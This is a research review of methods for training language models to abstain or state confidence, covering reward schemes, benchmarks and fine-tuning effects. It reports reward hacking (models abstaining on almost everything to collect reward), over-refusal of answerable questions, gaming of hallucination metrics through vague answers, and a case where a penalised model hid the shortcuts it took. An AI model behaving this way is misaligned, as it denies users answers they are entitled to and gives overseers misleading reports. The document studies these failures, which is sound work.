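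By this standard, the trained reports differ in how much they explain. A feature description such as "city names" identifies what activates a feature but not how the feature affects the answer. The weights reported by Plunkett and colleagues' models explain more, because they predict how a choice will change when an attribute changes, but they don't describe the steps the network uses to combine the attributes. Predicting the effect of removing a hint also identifies a cause. A confession identifies a violation but may not identify its cause.

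The addition example would make a good test. Researchers could use maps of a model's features to train it to describe its arithmetic, then replace the feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9 with the one for two numbers ending in 9, while keeping the printed answer the same. If the description changed to match, that would show it depends on the calculation itself. A model that had only learned that language models add in two parallel steps would give the same description as before.

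## Hedging training and the ways it can be gamed

Training a model to decline a question takes less information than training it to explain its answers, because the developer needs to know only the right answer, and not how the network reached its own. Several methods now train models to abstain when they are likely to be wrong, or to state how sure they are, and most of these methods reduce the number of wrong answers.

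A model can give fewer wrong answers without getting better at recognizing which questions it can answer correctly. It games hedging training when it raises its score without that improvement. It can do this by declining nearly everything, adding hedges that carry no information, giving shorter or vaguer answers, or abstaining because of how a question looks.

### Fine-tuning on "I don't know"

The simplest method sorts training questions by whether the model gets them right. *Purging the Gray Zone* (An, Lou and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual steps. The developer asks the model every question in a training set and checks the answers. The training target is the correct answer for questions the model got right and "I don't know" for questions it got wrong. Supervised fine-tuning on these targets then teaches the model to answer questions like the first group and decline questions like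 the second.

Some of these labels are misleading. If a model guesses a birthday correctly, the resulting training example encourages guessing, and if it has the answer but writes it in the wrong format, it learns to decline a question it could have answered. An and colleagues therefore trained a probe to predict from the activations whether the model would be right, and kept only the quarter of examples on which the probe's predictions were most confident. This raised Llama 3 8B's score on a combined measure of answering and abstaining from 74.4 to 77.1 out of 100 on TriviaQA, and from about 25 to a still poor 31 on the harder SimpleQA.

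A bigger problem is that the training transfers poorly to other kinds of question. In *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, An and Xu (2025) applied the standard method to Llama 3 8B, using fill-in-the-blank questions about facts. On new questions of the same kind, the share of correct answers fell from 48.8% to 40.5%. On TriviaQA, which the training had not covered, it fell from 68.4% to 26.3%, and on science exam questions from 65.3% to 14.6%. The model had evidently learned to decline questions of unfamiliar kinds, including many it used to answer correctly.

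### Rewarding abstention

In reinforcement learning, a developer can set the reward for abstaining between those for right and wrong answers. *TruthRL* (2025) gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for expressing uncertainty and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the model is more than 50% likely to be right.

*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which studies models that use a search tool, sets a different reward for each question. It first estimates the probability p that the model answers correctly. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention 1 − p. If p is 0.7, answering earns 0.7 on average and abstaining earns 0.3; if p is 0.2, answering earns 0.2 and abstaining 0.8. The method also adjusts the reward for abstaining when the model abstains too often or too rarely.

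According to *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), the size of the abstention reward directly controls the trade-off between accuracy and wrong answers. Moderate rewards reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models.

Training with a fixed reward gives a model one level of caution, whereas the open rubrics that Kalai and colleagues propose would let a single model adapt to the penalty stated in each question. An earlier attempt to train this ability failed because the model abstained equally often whatever confidence target it was given. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the failure to one step in a popular training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO samples several responses to the same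 question, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The resulting number determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that response.

Suppose a group of four responses contains two wrong answers and two abstentions. With a confidence target of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so the rewards are −9, −9, 0 and 0. Their average is −4.5 and their standard deviation is 4.5, so the normalized value is (−9 + 4.5)/4.5 = −1 for the wrong answers and +1 for the abstentions. With a target of 50%, a wrong answer loses 1 point. The average is then −0.5 and the standard deviation 0.5, so the values are again −1 and +1. The training signal is the same even though the penalty is nine times larger in the first case. He et al. found that most groups contained only one or two different rewards,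 so the model could learn little about the size of the penalty.

The researchers removed the division by the standard deviation and scaled down the rewards at high targets, where large penalties would otherwise have destabilised training. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters then declined to answer about 19% of questions at a target of 10%, and about 49% at a target of 90%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still below the 90% target. On competition mathematics problems, raising the target removed wrong answers much faster than correct ones, so the model was not just abstaining at random.

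### Rewarding stated confidence

A developer can also have the model answer every question and state its confidence as a number. The reward then uses a proper scoring rule, which gives the highest expected reward when the stated confidence equals the actual probability of being right. He and colleagues compare their method with one of this kind, called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. Its reward is

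r = y − (y − c)²

where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. The squared term is known as the Brier score.

Take a model whose answer has a 30% chance of being right. If it states 90% confidence, it earns 1 − 0.01 = 0.99 when right and −0.81 when wrong. Its expected reward is

0.3 × 0.99 − 0.7 × 0.81 = −0.27

If it states 30%, it earns 0.51 when right and −0.09 when wrong, and the expected reward is

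0.3 × 0.51 − 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.09

No other stated confidence would earn more. He and colleagues also prove that this reward is equivalent to testing the model at every confidence threshold at once, where the model answers whenever its stated confidence is above the threshold. An application can choose its own threshold later. A medical service might show only answers with at least 90% confidence, while a quiz app might show all of them.

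The first y in the formula, which rewards correctness, is essential. Without it, an answer with a 30% chance of being right and an honest confidence of 30% has an expected reward of −0.21, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% scores zero. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) show in *Abstention as an Action* that on any question where a calibrated model has less than a 50% chance of being right, a pure Brier reward favours giving a worse answer and honestly reporting lower confidence in it. They recommend giving correctness more weight than the Brier score.

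An and Xu ran into a similar problem in practice. They sampled ten answers to each question and grouped those with the same meaning. They rewarded the model for marking its answer "sure" if it belonged to a group of at least five, and "unsure" otherwise. Without a separate reward for correctness, Qwen2.5 7B earned rewards for wrong answers marked "unsure" and in effect abstained on almost every question. An and Xu call this reward hacking, earning a high reward in a way the developer did not intend. Their results were best when correctness had more weight than confidence, as Che and colleagues' calculation would suggest.

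### Declining everything

Even a reward that seems sensible can train a model to refuse every question. Che and colleagues examined a common scheme that gives 1 point for a correct answer, a penalty for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. An ideal decision-maker would answer whenever its chance of being right was high enough. But training adjusts weights that affect many questions at once. If answering every training question would lose points overall, training lowers the probability of answering in general, including on questions the model can answer.

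Once a model rarely answers, it gets little evidence that answering would pay. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, and one might expect this to pull the model back. Che and colleagues show why it may not. If the model answers with probability σ(v), where σ is the function that converts any number v into a probability, the reward and the penalty both act on v with a strength proportional to

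σ′(v) = σ(v) × (1 − σ(v))

This factor approaches zero as the probability of answering does, so both forces weaken. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from a negative value towards zero, so the training curve appears to show improvement.

Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard trivia questions and tracked 500 easy questions kept out of training. Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering these 500 questions fell from 100% to below 1% in all three runs. When they forced the model to answer, it still got 94% to 97% right. In a control experiment, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, and the median stayed at 100%. In a single run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the median fell just as quickly and took more than 6,000 steps to recover.

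*KARL* (2026) describes a similar "abstention trap" that arises when the reward for abstaining is fixed. Early in training, most of the groups of responses from which the model learned about abstention contained only wrong answers and abstentions, so abstaining always earned the higher reward within them.

These collapses can be avoided. Che and colleagues chose a mixture on which answering everything would lose points, and they made their model decide with its first token whether to answer or refuse. They suggest that *TruthRL* avoided runaway refusal because it used a penalty of only 1 and perhaps an easier mixture. To prevent the collapse, they make the model answer every question during training, reward its confidence and correctness, and apply a confidence threshold only once the model is in use. With this method, the share of questions that the small model was confident enough to answer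 rose from 47% to about 80%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. But they read the confidence from the model's activations with a probe, so the experiment doesn't show that the model would learn to state its confidence accurately in words.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gives an openly uncertain answer the same full reward as a correct one, so a model that declined every question would get a perfect score. In practice, Qwen3-8B abstained on 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a factual test, and on 27.5% of those in GPQA, an expert-level test. The paper's explanation is that keeping confident answers and hedging the rest is the easiest way to earn the reward without changing the model much. This is plausible, but it assumes that training keeps the model close to its starting point, and Che and colleagues found that such a constraint can fail.

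### Empty hedges and vaguer answers

A model could add "I may be mistaken" to every answer. If the grader counts a hedged error as uncertainty instead of an error, the model's score rises, but users learn nothing about which answers to doubt. Che and colleagues warn that proper scoring rules become somewhat less effective when the grader is a language model that gives credit for hedged wording.

Numerical confidence can be just as uninformative. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on half of its questions and a 10% chance on the other half. If it states 50% every time, it is perfectly calibrated, because half of its answers are right. A test that reports only calibration would miss the problem, but the Brier score would show it, because the average squared error is 0.25 for always stating 50% and 0.09 for stating 90% and 10% where they apply.

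A model can game the grading of longer answers by leaving things out. If a biography contains ten claims and eight are true, a grader that measures the share of true claims gives it 80%. Cutting the biography to its three safest claims could raise the score to 100%. Replacing a date with "in the twentieth century" has a similar effect. Omitting a doubtful detail is often the honest choice, so a short or vague answer counts as gaming only if the model could have supplied more. To detect this, a grader also has to measure how much of the requested information the answer contains.

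In October 2026, Google reported in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally been applied to a model's written reasoning during one training run. Google found that the model then discussed fewer shortcuts openly, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The penalty had nothing to do with hedging, so the case is only an analogy, but it shows how training aimed at a model's words can change what the model discloses more than what it does. A reward for cautious phrasing carries the same risk.

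### Trust-Align on DeclineCraft

To detect blanket abstention, a test needs questions the model should answer as well as questions it should decline. *DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) presents such a test, built from a wiki about the video game Minecraft. It has 700 questions with answers on wiki pages from before April 2025, and 300 about features that appear only on later pages. The models can search the older pages, and in the main condition they receive five passages for each question.

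One test question was how many armour points copper horse armour provides. The wiki first documented this item in July 2025. Gemma 4 31B correctly replied that the passages did not contain the answer. Llama 3.3 70B, tested without passages, gave a made-up value of 8 instead of the correct 4. Qwen3 32B replied that the item did not exist. Thakur and colleagues count such denials as failures, because a model with only old information has no basis for ruling out later additions. Ardoin and colleagues accepted such denials.

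Thakur and colleagues tested two Trust-Align models, versions of Qwen2.5 that other researchers had trained to answer only from retrieved documents and to abstain otherwise. The table's attempt rates for the original models are approximate because they are calculated from the reported accuracies.

| Model | Correct abstention on unanswerable questions | Answerable questions attempted | Accuracy on all answerable questions |
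|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 35.7% | about 98% | 49.1% |
| Trust-Align 3B | 89.3% | 43.6% | 22.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 57.0% | about 96% | 57.9% |
| Trust-Align 7B | 89.7% | 42.7% | 24.5% |

The training worked very well on the unanswerable questions, but the models also declined more than half of the questions they should have answered, and their accuracy fell by more than half. If they had learned to pick out the questions they could answer, their accuracy on those they attempted should have risen clearly. It rose only slightly for the smaller model, from 50.3% to 52.2%, and fell for the larger one, from 60.5% to 57.4%. The original 3B model had scored 43.2% on the questions that Trust-Align 3B declined, not far below its overall 49.1%.

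Thakur and colleagues point out that Trust-Align was made for a setting in which a model should decline to give any answer the documents do not state. Their test also accepts answers from the model's own knowledge. This difference can explain only a small part of the over-abstention, because the search returned the passage with the answer for 91% of the answerable questions.

A prompt can produce much the same behaviour without training. When Thakur and colleagues told other models to answer only from the supplied passage, the models declined to answer 93% to 99% of a sample of unanswerable questions, but also 33% to 78% of the answerable ones. In this test, each model saw only one passage, which often lacked the answer.

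The prompt also accounts for much of the apparent success of Abstain-R1, a 3B model trained with reinforcement learning to abstain and to state what information is missing. It correctly abstained on 87.7% of the unanswerable questions and attempted 73.1% of the answerable ones. With the same prompt template, the original Qwen model abstained on 75.7% and attempted 75.9%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with its reasoning switched off, matched Abstain-R1's abstention rate and attempted 78.7% of the answerable questions. Thakur and colleagues conclude that the special training moved models along the existing trade-off between answering and abstaining without improving it.

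### Abstaining because the option is there

*LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines how the wording of a question can trigger abstention. The researchers asked three models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4-nano, to classify statements in logic problems as true or false. Every problem had a definite answer. When the researchers added "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time on average, and accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. This effect, which they call abstention inflation, was small on ordinary multiple-choice questions about subjects such as science and medicine.

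The option's wording hardly mattered, as replacing "Unknown" with "Triangular" or "Cerulean" changed the abstention rate by at most 6.2 points. One model wrote that it would choose "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty". When Ling and colleagues removed the extra option and repeated the questions on which the models had abstained, the models got about 66% right. Asked why they had abstained, the models answered in at least 94.6% of cases that the question was objectively unanswerable, although every question had an answer.

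Ling and colleagues conclude that the models imitate abstention and can often answer the questions they decline, but the result only partly supports this. Random guessing gets 50% of true-or-false questions right, so a score of 66% is what we would expect from a model that can solve about a third of them and guesses on the rest. With a confidence threshold of 75%, abstaining on such questions would usually be correct. A model could also reasonably interpret an out-of-place third option as "neither".

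The models' written reasoning gives better evidence for a surface effect. In 40.6% of the cases where a model chose "Unknown", a separate program judged that the model's reasoning had already reached the correct conclusion. Having "Unknown" as a third option should not make a model abandon a correct answer it has already reached. The program makes many mistakes, although the researchers checked 300 cases by hand.

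### A hallucination rate that falls with abstention

In November 2025, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, launched AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of 6,000 questions on 42 topics. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the paper that introduced it, cites Kalai and colleagues' criticism of tests that reward guessing. The benchmark reports accuracy, a hallucination rate and an index that combines right and wrong answers.

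The hallucination rate is easy to misread. Artificial Analysis defines it for the current version, 1.1, as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The hallucination rate leaves correct answers out of the denominator, so it measures how often the model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a correct one. A model with 57% accuracy and an 86% hallucination rate fails to answer 43% of questions correctly. It gives wrong answers to 86% of those, which is about 37% of all questions, not 86%.

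Suppose this model declines half of all questions at random. Its correct answers fall to 28.5% and its wrong answers to 18.5%, so its hallucination rate becomes 18.5/71.5, or about 26%. The rate has dropped by 60 percentage points, although the model has learned nothing about which answers are wrong. If it declined every question, the rate would be zero.

The index is harder to game. According to Artificial Analysis, it rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and does not penalise refusals, on a scale from −100 to 100. The model in the example starts with an index of 57 − 37 = 20, which drops to 10 when it declines half of the questions at random. But a model that gives more wrong answers than right ones has a negative index, and could raise it to zero by declining everything. Che and colleagues calculate that at least 33 of the leading models in the original 2025 results, out of a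 little over 36, had a negative index.

Even a score that combines accuracy and hallucination rate can reward random abstention. Raschka, who writes about machine learning, lists the weights in version 5.0 of Artificial Analysis's general Intelligence Index as 10% for AA-Omniscience accuracy and 5% for the non-hallucination rate. If the non-hallucination rate is simply 100% minus the hallucination rate, the example model earns 5.7 + 0.7 = 6.4 of the 15 available points. If it declined a quarter of the questions at random, which requires no knowledge of its limits, its accuracy would fall to about 43% and its hallucination rate to about 48%, and its score would rise to about 6.9 points, a small gain.

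Published hallucination rates vary widely. *Bigger models are not the way* (arrowtsx.dev, June 2026) quotes 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 86% for GPT-5.5, 48% for Claude Fable 5, 36% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 28% for GLM-5.2. The post says that GPT-5.5 hallucinates three times as much as GLM-5.2. That ratio holds for the quoted rates, but not necessarily for the share of all questions answered wrongly, which also depends on accuracy.

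The best recent result is from Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which was unreleased at the time. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports that it had the lowest rate among models that answered at least 45% of questions correctly. This minimum excludes models that get a low rate by declining nearly everything. At most 55% of Carbon's responses were not correct, and 4.2% of those were wrong answers, so it answered no more than about 2.3% of all questions wrongly. Random abstention could not plausibly produce this result, so the model must be good at telling its correct answers from its wrong ones, at least on this benchmark.

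### Tests that are harder to game

The best way to address these problems is to vary the penalty for errors and count the questions a model wrongly declines. He et al. use a score that does both. At a confidence target p, a correct answer scores 1 − p, a wrong answer −p and an abstention 0. The final score is the average over several targets.

The model from the earlier example has a 90% chance of being right on half of its questions and a 10% chance on the other half. The table shows its expected score per question under different strategies.

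| Strategy | p = 0 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.8 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 0.50 | 0.00 | −0.30 | 0.07 |
| Decline everything | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Decline half at random | 0.25 | 0.00 | −0.15 | 0.03 |
| Answer everything, except at p = 0.8, where it declines everything | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| Decline the doubtful half | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| Decline the doubtful half, except at p = 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

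Blanket abstention and random abstention both do badly. The score of 0.17 shows that a model can still gain something by following the stated target without identifying which of its answers are doubtful. To rule this out, evaluators also need to check that accuracy on attempted questions rises with the target.

On SimpleQA, He and colleagues' method raised the score of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from −0.309 to −0.132, mainly because the model gave fewer wrong answers at high accuracy targets. A model that declined every question would still have done better, with a score of zero. The trained model's accuracy on the questions it attempted was about 37 percentage points below the target on average, the same as with ordinary training. He and colleagues say that errors on such questions more often come from missing facts, which leaves less room for telling answerable questions from unanswerable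 ones. This limitation is serious because models confabulate most on questions about obscure facts.

An and Xu count wrongly declined questions differently, by first recording which questions the original model answers correctly. After the training, they score the model separately on answering those questions correctly and on abstaining from the rest. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two, which is zero if either is zero, so a model that declines every question scores zero. Lucky guesses remain a problem, because any correct answer from the original model counts as knowledge.

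Detecting abstention in response to surface cues requires a different kind of check. Thakur and colleagues discarded candidate questions containing words such as "new" or "recently", which would have revealed that a question was about a later feature. They then trained a simple classifier to tell answerable from unanswerable questions by their phrasing, and its AUROC was only 0.57, close to chance. Artificial Analysis now tests whether a model's decision stays the same when the options move, the wording changes or the question is negated. Adding an irrelevant option such as "Cerulean" would be a natural extension.

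If a developer varies the penalties, topics and wording between these tests, fewer shortcuts work on all of them, so the most reliable way for a model to score well is to recognise which of its answers are likely to be wrong. A model could still learn to do well on every test and behave differently elsewhere, or later fine-tuning could undo what it learned.

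## Whether learned hedging survives further fine-tuning

Companies often fine-tune a chatbot again after its release, for example to teach it new facts, a specialised field or better reasoning. This can stop it from abstaining on questions it can't answer, even if the company didn't intend that. Someone could also remove abstention on purpose by training a model to answer everything. It would not be surprising if that worked, since the model learned to abstain through training. The unintended loss is more worrying because the company may not notice it.

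### Abstention after learning invented facts

Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *SEAT*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 20 contracts between made-up companies, with 20 questions and answers about each. In separate runs, they used 200 fictional authors or news from the first half of 2025, which came after the model's training data ended. They asked each fine-tuned model 187 questions about things that don't exist, such as the rules of an imaginary sport called "ftszeqohwq". Human judges counted a reply as an abstention only if it clearly admitted ignorance and referred to the question.

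Shen and colleagues checked the original model and found that it could abstain on unknown topics, though they give no score. For example, it replied that it was not aware of any death announced by Kevin Farrell on 21 April 2025, when Farrell had announced the death of Pope Francis. After full fine-tuning on the unrelated contracts, the model answered "The death of a 14-year-old boy". After LoRA, which saves computing resources by keeping the original weights fixed and training small additional matrices, it answered "Ringo Starr's".

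The table shows how often the fine-tuned Llama models abstained on the 187 questions.

| Training method | Contracts | Authors | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LoRA | 0% | 12.7% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning with abstention examples mixed in | 80.6% | 48.7% | 65.4% |
| SEAT | 95.4% | 97.7% | 97.7% |

Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B also stopped abstaining entirely after full fine-tuning, and after LoRA it abstained on 5% to 15% of the questions.

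This fine-tuning was extreme because the models learned to reproduce the training answers almost word for word, and none of those answers was "I don't know". *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller loss of hedging after fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from different Wikipedia articles. The fine-tuned model still refused unanswerable questions 14 to 51 percentage points more often than answerable ones, depending on the test.

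### Unfamiliar facts in the training data

In 2024, Gekhman and colleagues found that models hallucinated more as fine-tuning taught them facts missing from their pretraining. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) summarises another finding from that year, that a fine-tuned model answers unknown questions much as it was trained to answer unfamiliar ones. If the training answers were confident, the model learns to answer confidently whenever it lacks the facts. According to *PRISM* (2026), Ghosal and colleagues (2024) found that training on poorly stored facts can also make a model give generic answers even when it has the relevant knowledge.

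Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, tested how training on unfamiliar facts affects refusals. They split the answers in a set of training conversations into single claims and tested whether the base model, Qwen 3 4B, could recall each claim by asking it several questions. They then built three training sets, each with 1,777 ordinary answers and 302 refusals. The base model could recall all the factual claims in the ordinary answers in one set, half of those in another and none of those in the third.

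The researchers asked each trained model for biographies of 500 people. The model trained only on known claims refused 214 times, the one trained on an even mixture 13 times, and the one trained only on unknown claims 4 times. All three had seen the same number of refusals in training, so the unknown claims in the other training answers had almost cancelled out the refusals' effect. Answers in the training sets with more unknown claims also contained fewer claims, which might explain some of the difference but probably not a drop from 214 to 13.

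When Becker and colleagues removed unknown claims from the full dataset, the share of correct claims in the biographies rose from 36% to 56%, but the number of correct claims fell by half because the model refused so often. On a separate test, the model also refused more questions that it should have answered.

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation for the 2024 results, which is that the model gets worse at recalling facts it used to know. They trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on 8,000 facts it knew and 8,000 it didn't, then tested it on other facts it had known before training. Its accuracy on these peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 percentage points as it learned the new facts. When the training data contained only known facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

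To find the cause, Kaplan and colleagues invented places and assigned them to countries. Some had city-like names, such as "Bergadena", and others had random labels, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Learning a million facts about city-like names cost up to 39 points of accuracy on real places, whereas a million facts about random labels cost at most 4. The researchers explain this by treating the model as a memory that links an internal representation k of each place to its country. To a first approximation, learning that a new place j lies in country a changes the score of any country y for an old place h by

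Δ = η × ⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩ × ⟨k_j, k_h⟩

Here η is the learning rate, u_y and u_a are the output directions for the two countries, and ū is the average output direction under the model's current prediction. The last factor measures how similarly the model represents the two places. It represents "Bergadena" much like Milan, so learning that Bergadena is in Greece also shifts its prediction for Milan towards Greece.

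Kaplan and colleagues reduced the loss from 15 points to about 2 by penalising the model when its outputs moved away from those of an earlier copy of itself. The model still learned almost all the new facts, which shows that learning does not inevitably cause the errors.

But they measured forgotten facts rather than abstention. Similarity between names can't fully explain the loss of abstention, because in Shen and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning on real news also eliminated abstention on questions about nonsense words. Becker and colleagues' result suggests a simpler explanation, that a model trained to state facts it doesn't know learns to answer regardless of what it knows.

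### Whether the internal signal survives

Fine-tuning could destroy the model's internal signal of what it doesn't know, or leave the signal intact but stop it from affecting the answer. Shen and colleagues projected the final layer's activations onto the few directions along which activations for unverifiable questions varied most. In the original Llama, activations for familiar facts were clearly separate from those for questions about the invented contracts and authors. After full fine-tuning on the contracts, activations for familiar facts and the newly learned contracts overlapped completely with those for the invented authors, which the model had never seen. LoRA reduced the separation similarly.

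Shi and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion with probes. They trained a classifier on the original Llama 3.1's activations to tell answerable questions from questions with false premises, then applied it to the fine-tuned model without retraining it. The classifier still worked well after both LoRA and full fine-tuning. They conclude that the model keeps its awareness of what it doesn't know and loses only the ability to express it.

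These results may be compatible. A plot of the directions with the most variation can miss a difference that a probe would find in another direction. The final layer is also close to the output, so it should change when the model switches from refusing to answering, whatever happens in earlier layers. But a false premise such as a leopard with wings is easy to spot from the question, unlike an invented author with an ordinary name, so the probes don't show that the signal for missing facts survived.

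Shi and colleagues also point out that the fine-tuned model's honesty recovered after only 60 steps of training on "I don't know" examples. This is weaker evidence than it seems. They measure honesty with an F1 score, which combines the share of refusals that were right with the share of unanswerable questions the model refused. If half of the questions are unanswerable, a model that refuses everything gets

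F1 = 2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1) ≈ 0.67

In their main results on false premises, this kind of retraining raised the score from 0.57 to 0.69. But the gap between refusal rates on unanswerable and answerable questions shrank from 23 to 21 points. The model refused more often without being more selective, much like the Trust-Align models that Thakur and colleagues tested.

### Ways to preserve abstention

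The method Shen and colleagues propose, called SEAT, tries to prevent the loss during fine-tuning. First, it freezes a random 80% of the model's weights and trains only the rest. Second, for each training example it makes a copy in which a random invented name replaces the subject. The model should not have an answer for the copy, so the method penalises it for responding differently from the original model. The full training loss is

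L = L_new + γ × KL(p_original ‖ p_tuned)

L_new is the ordinary loss on the new facts. The KL term measures how far the fine-tuned model's token probabilities on the altered examples have moved from the original ones, and γ sets the term's weight, which is 1 here.

After training on the contracts, Llama abstained on 95% of the nonsense questions with both the penalty and frozen weights, compared with 63% with the penalty alone and 81% with frozen weights alone. Shen and colleagues also asked models trained on the contracts about the authors, and models trained on the authors about the contracts. The models still abstained 91% to 96% of the time. This is a harder test because these questions contain no giveaway such as the word "imaginary".

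The method has little effect on performance. The models learned the new facts almost perfectly, and Llama's accuracy on school mathematics fell only from 76.3% to 74.3%. But the method requires extra computation for the altered copies, and someone has to identify the subject of each example and tune the share of frozen weights. It also preserves how the original model responded to unknown names, so if that model made up answers, the new one would too. Shen and colleagues checked for over-abstention and found that the models still answered 99% of familiar questions correctly. But these were easy questions, such as who wrote *Romeo and Juliet*, so the check doesn't measure whether the models decline obscure questions they could answer.

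Mixing abstention examples into the new training data is simpler, but the model may not stay selective about which questions it refuses. When Shi and colleagues tried this with HotpotQA, the model refused false-premise questions only 2 percentage points more often than answerable ones.

Their own method repairs a model after fine-tuning. It finds neurons that matter for abstention but not for the new task, and restores the original values of those that changed most. It then adjusts the restored neurons to work with the rest of the network. Across five tests, the repair raised the average gap between refusal rates on unanswerable and answerable questions from 31 to 43 points, while retraining on "I don't know" raised it to 33. The repair barely changed accuracy on HotpotQA, but retraining lowered it from 30.7% to 27.1%. The repair needs 256 examples and takes about four minutes, but the developer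 must have the original weights.

### Abstention at each stage of training

Chatbots go through several rounds of training before release, and each could weaken what an earlier one taught. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) measured abstention in 20 models with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some questions have no known answer, contain a false premise or have an answer that has changed since training. Others depend on opinion or leave out essential information, such as a dog's weight in a question about its dose of medicine. A reply counts as an abstention if it admits ignorance, expresses uncertainty, asks for clarification or points out the problem. A small language model graded the replies and agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

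Kirichenko and colleagues tested the stages separately using Tülu 3, a series of models built on Llama 3.1 with a public checkpoint after each stage. The stages were supervised fine-tuning, then training on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer. The table shows the share of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained and its accuracy on answerable ones, averaged over the datasets.

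| Stage | Abstention, 8B | Accuracy, 8B | Abstention, 70B | Accuracy, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44% | 42% | 49% | 50% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 43% | 65% | 57% | 70% |
| Preference training | 53% | 74% | 67% | 79% |
| Verifiable rewards | 51% | 75% | 66% | 79% |

Kirichenko and colleagues emphasise the decline after the last stage, but it averages only 1 or 2 percentage points and could easily be noise. The clearer loss came earlier, when supervised fine-tuning of the 8B model sharply reduced abstention on questions with missing context. They suggest that the training data contained too few such questions. The gains are also somewhat uncertain, because Tülu's training data included examples from one of the benchmark's source datasets.

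Verifiable rewards don't always reduce abstention. Becker and colleagues asked three checkpoints of a newer model, OLMo 3 7B, for the same 500 biographies. The model refused 9 times after supervised fine-tuning, 200 times after preference training and 229 times after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The share of correct claims rose from 31% to 46% and then 52%. This doesn't contradict the Tülu result, because declining to write an obscure person's biography is different from noticing a missing detail in a mathematics problem.

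### Reasoning models

Kirichenko and colleagues found much larger losses in two models fine-tuned for reasoning. DeepSeek R1 Distill abstained on 46% of unanswerable questions, compared with 66% for its base model, Llama 3.3 70B. The other model, s1.1, abstained on 43%, compared with 71% for Qwen2.5 32B. The paper's headline 24% drop is the average of these two differences in percentage points, and the relative loss is about a third.

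The models often invented the missing information and used it to solve the problem. They expressed uncertainty more often in their reasoning traces than in their final answers. When the researchers allowed s1.1 a longer trace, its accuracy rose, but it abstained just as often on one set of mathematics problems and less often on another.

*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) blames the incentive that Kalai and colleagues describe, in this case reinforcement learning that doesn't reward abstaining. That incentive may well matter for other models, but it can't directly explain these two cases, because developers made both models by supervised fine-tuning on another model's reasoning traces. Imitating traces that almost always end in an answer could have the same effect. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 abstained on 66% of the unanswerable questions, close to GPT-4o's 69%, so a large drop in abstention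 is not inevitable.

Reinforcement learning can also improve abstention in reasoning models. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes training that rewards correct decisions to answer or abstain and discourages repetitive reasoning. The trained models guessed less often on unanswerable questions, probably partly because about 60% of the training questions were unanswerable.

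### How newer models do

*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models on 194 multiple-choice questions based on Arctic research. Every question included an option to abstain. The questions came in two versions, one with the correct answer among the options and one with a wrong answer in its place.

When the correct answer was present, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained and ChatGPT 5.6 Sol almost never did. Two Gemini models abstained about 6% of the time, three Claude models abstained 36% to 49% of the time, and ChatGPT Astra abstained 63% of the time. Removing the correct answer raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average. The increase was statistically significant only for Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, at about 11 points each.

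Wilcox and colleagues count every abstention in the first version as false, which seems too strict when a model doesn't know the answer. Astra's overall score implies that when a correct option was available and it answered, it was right about nine times out of ten, so its caution was far from random. But it picked a wrong answer about a quarter of the time when no option was correct. The large difference between models from the same company suggests that abstention depends heavily on how developers train a model, although the study doesn't compare training methods.

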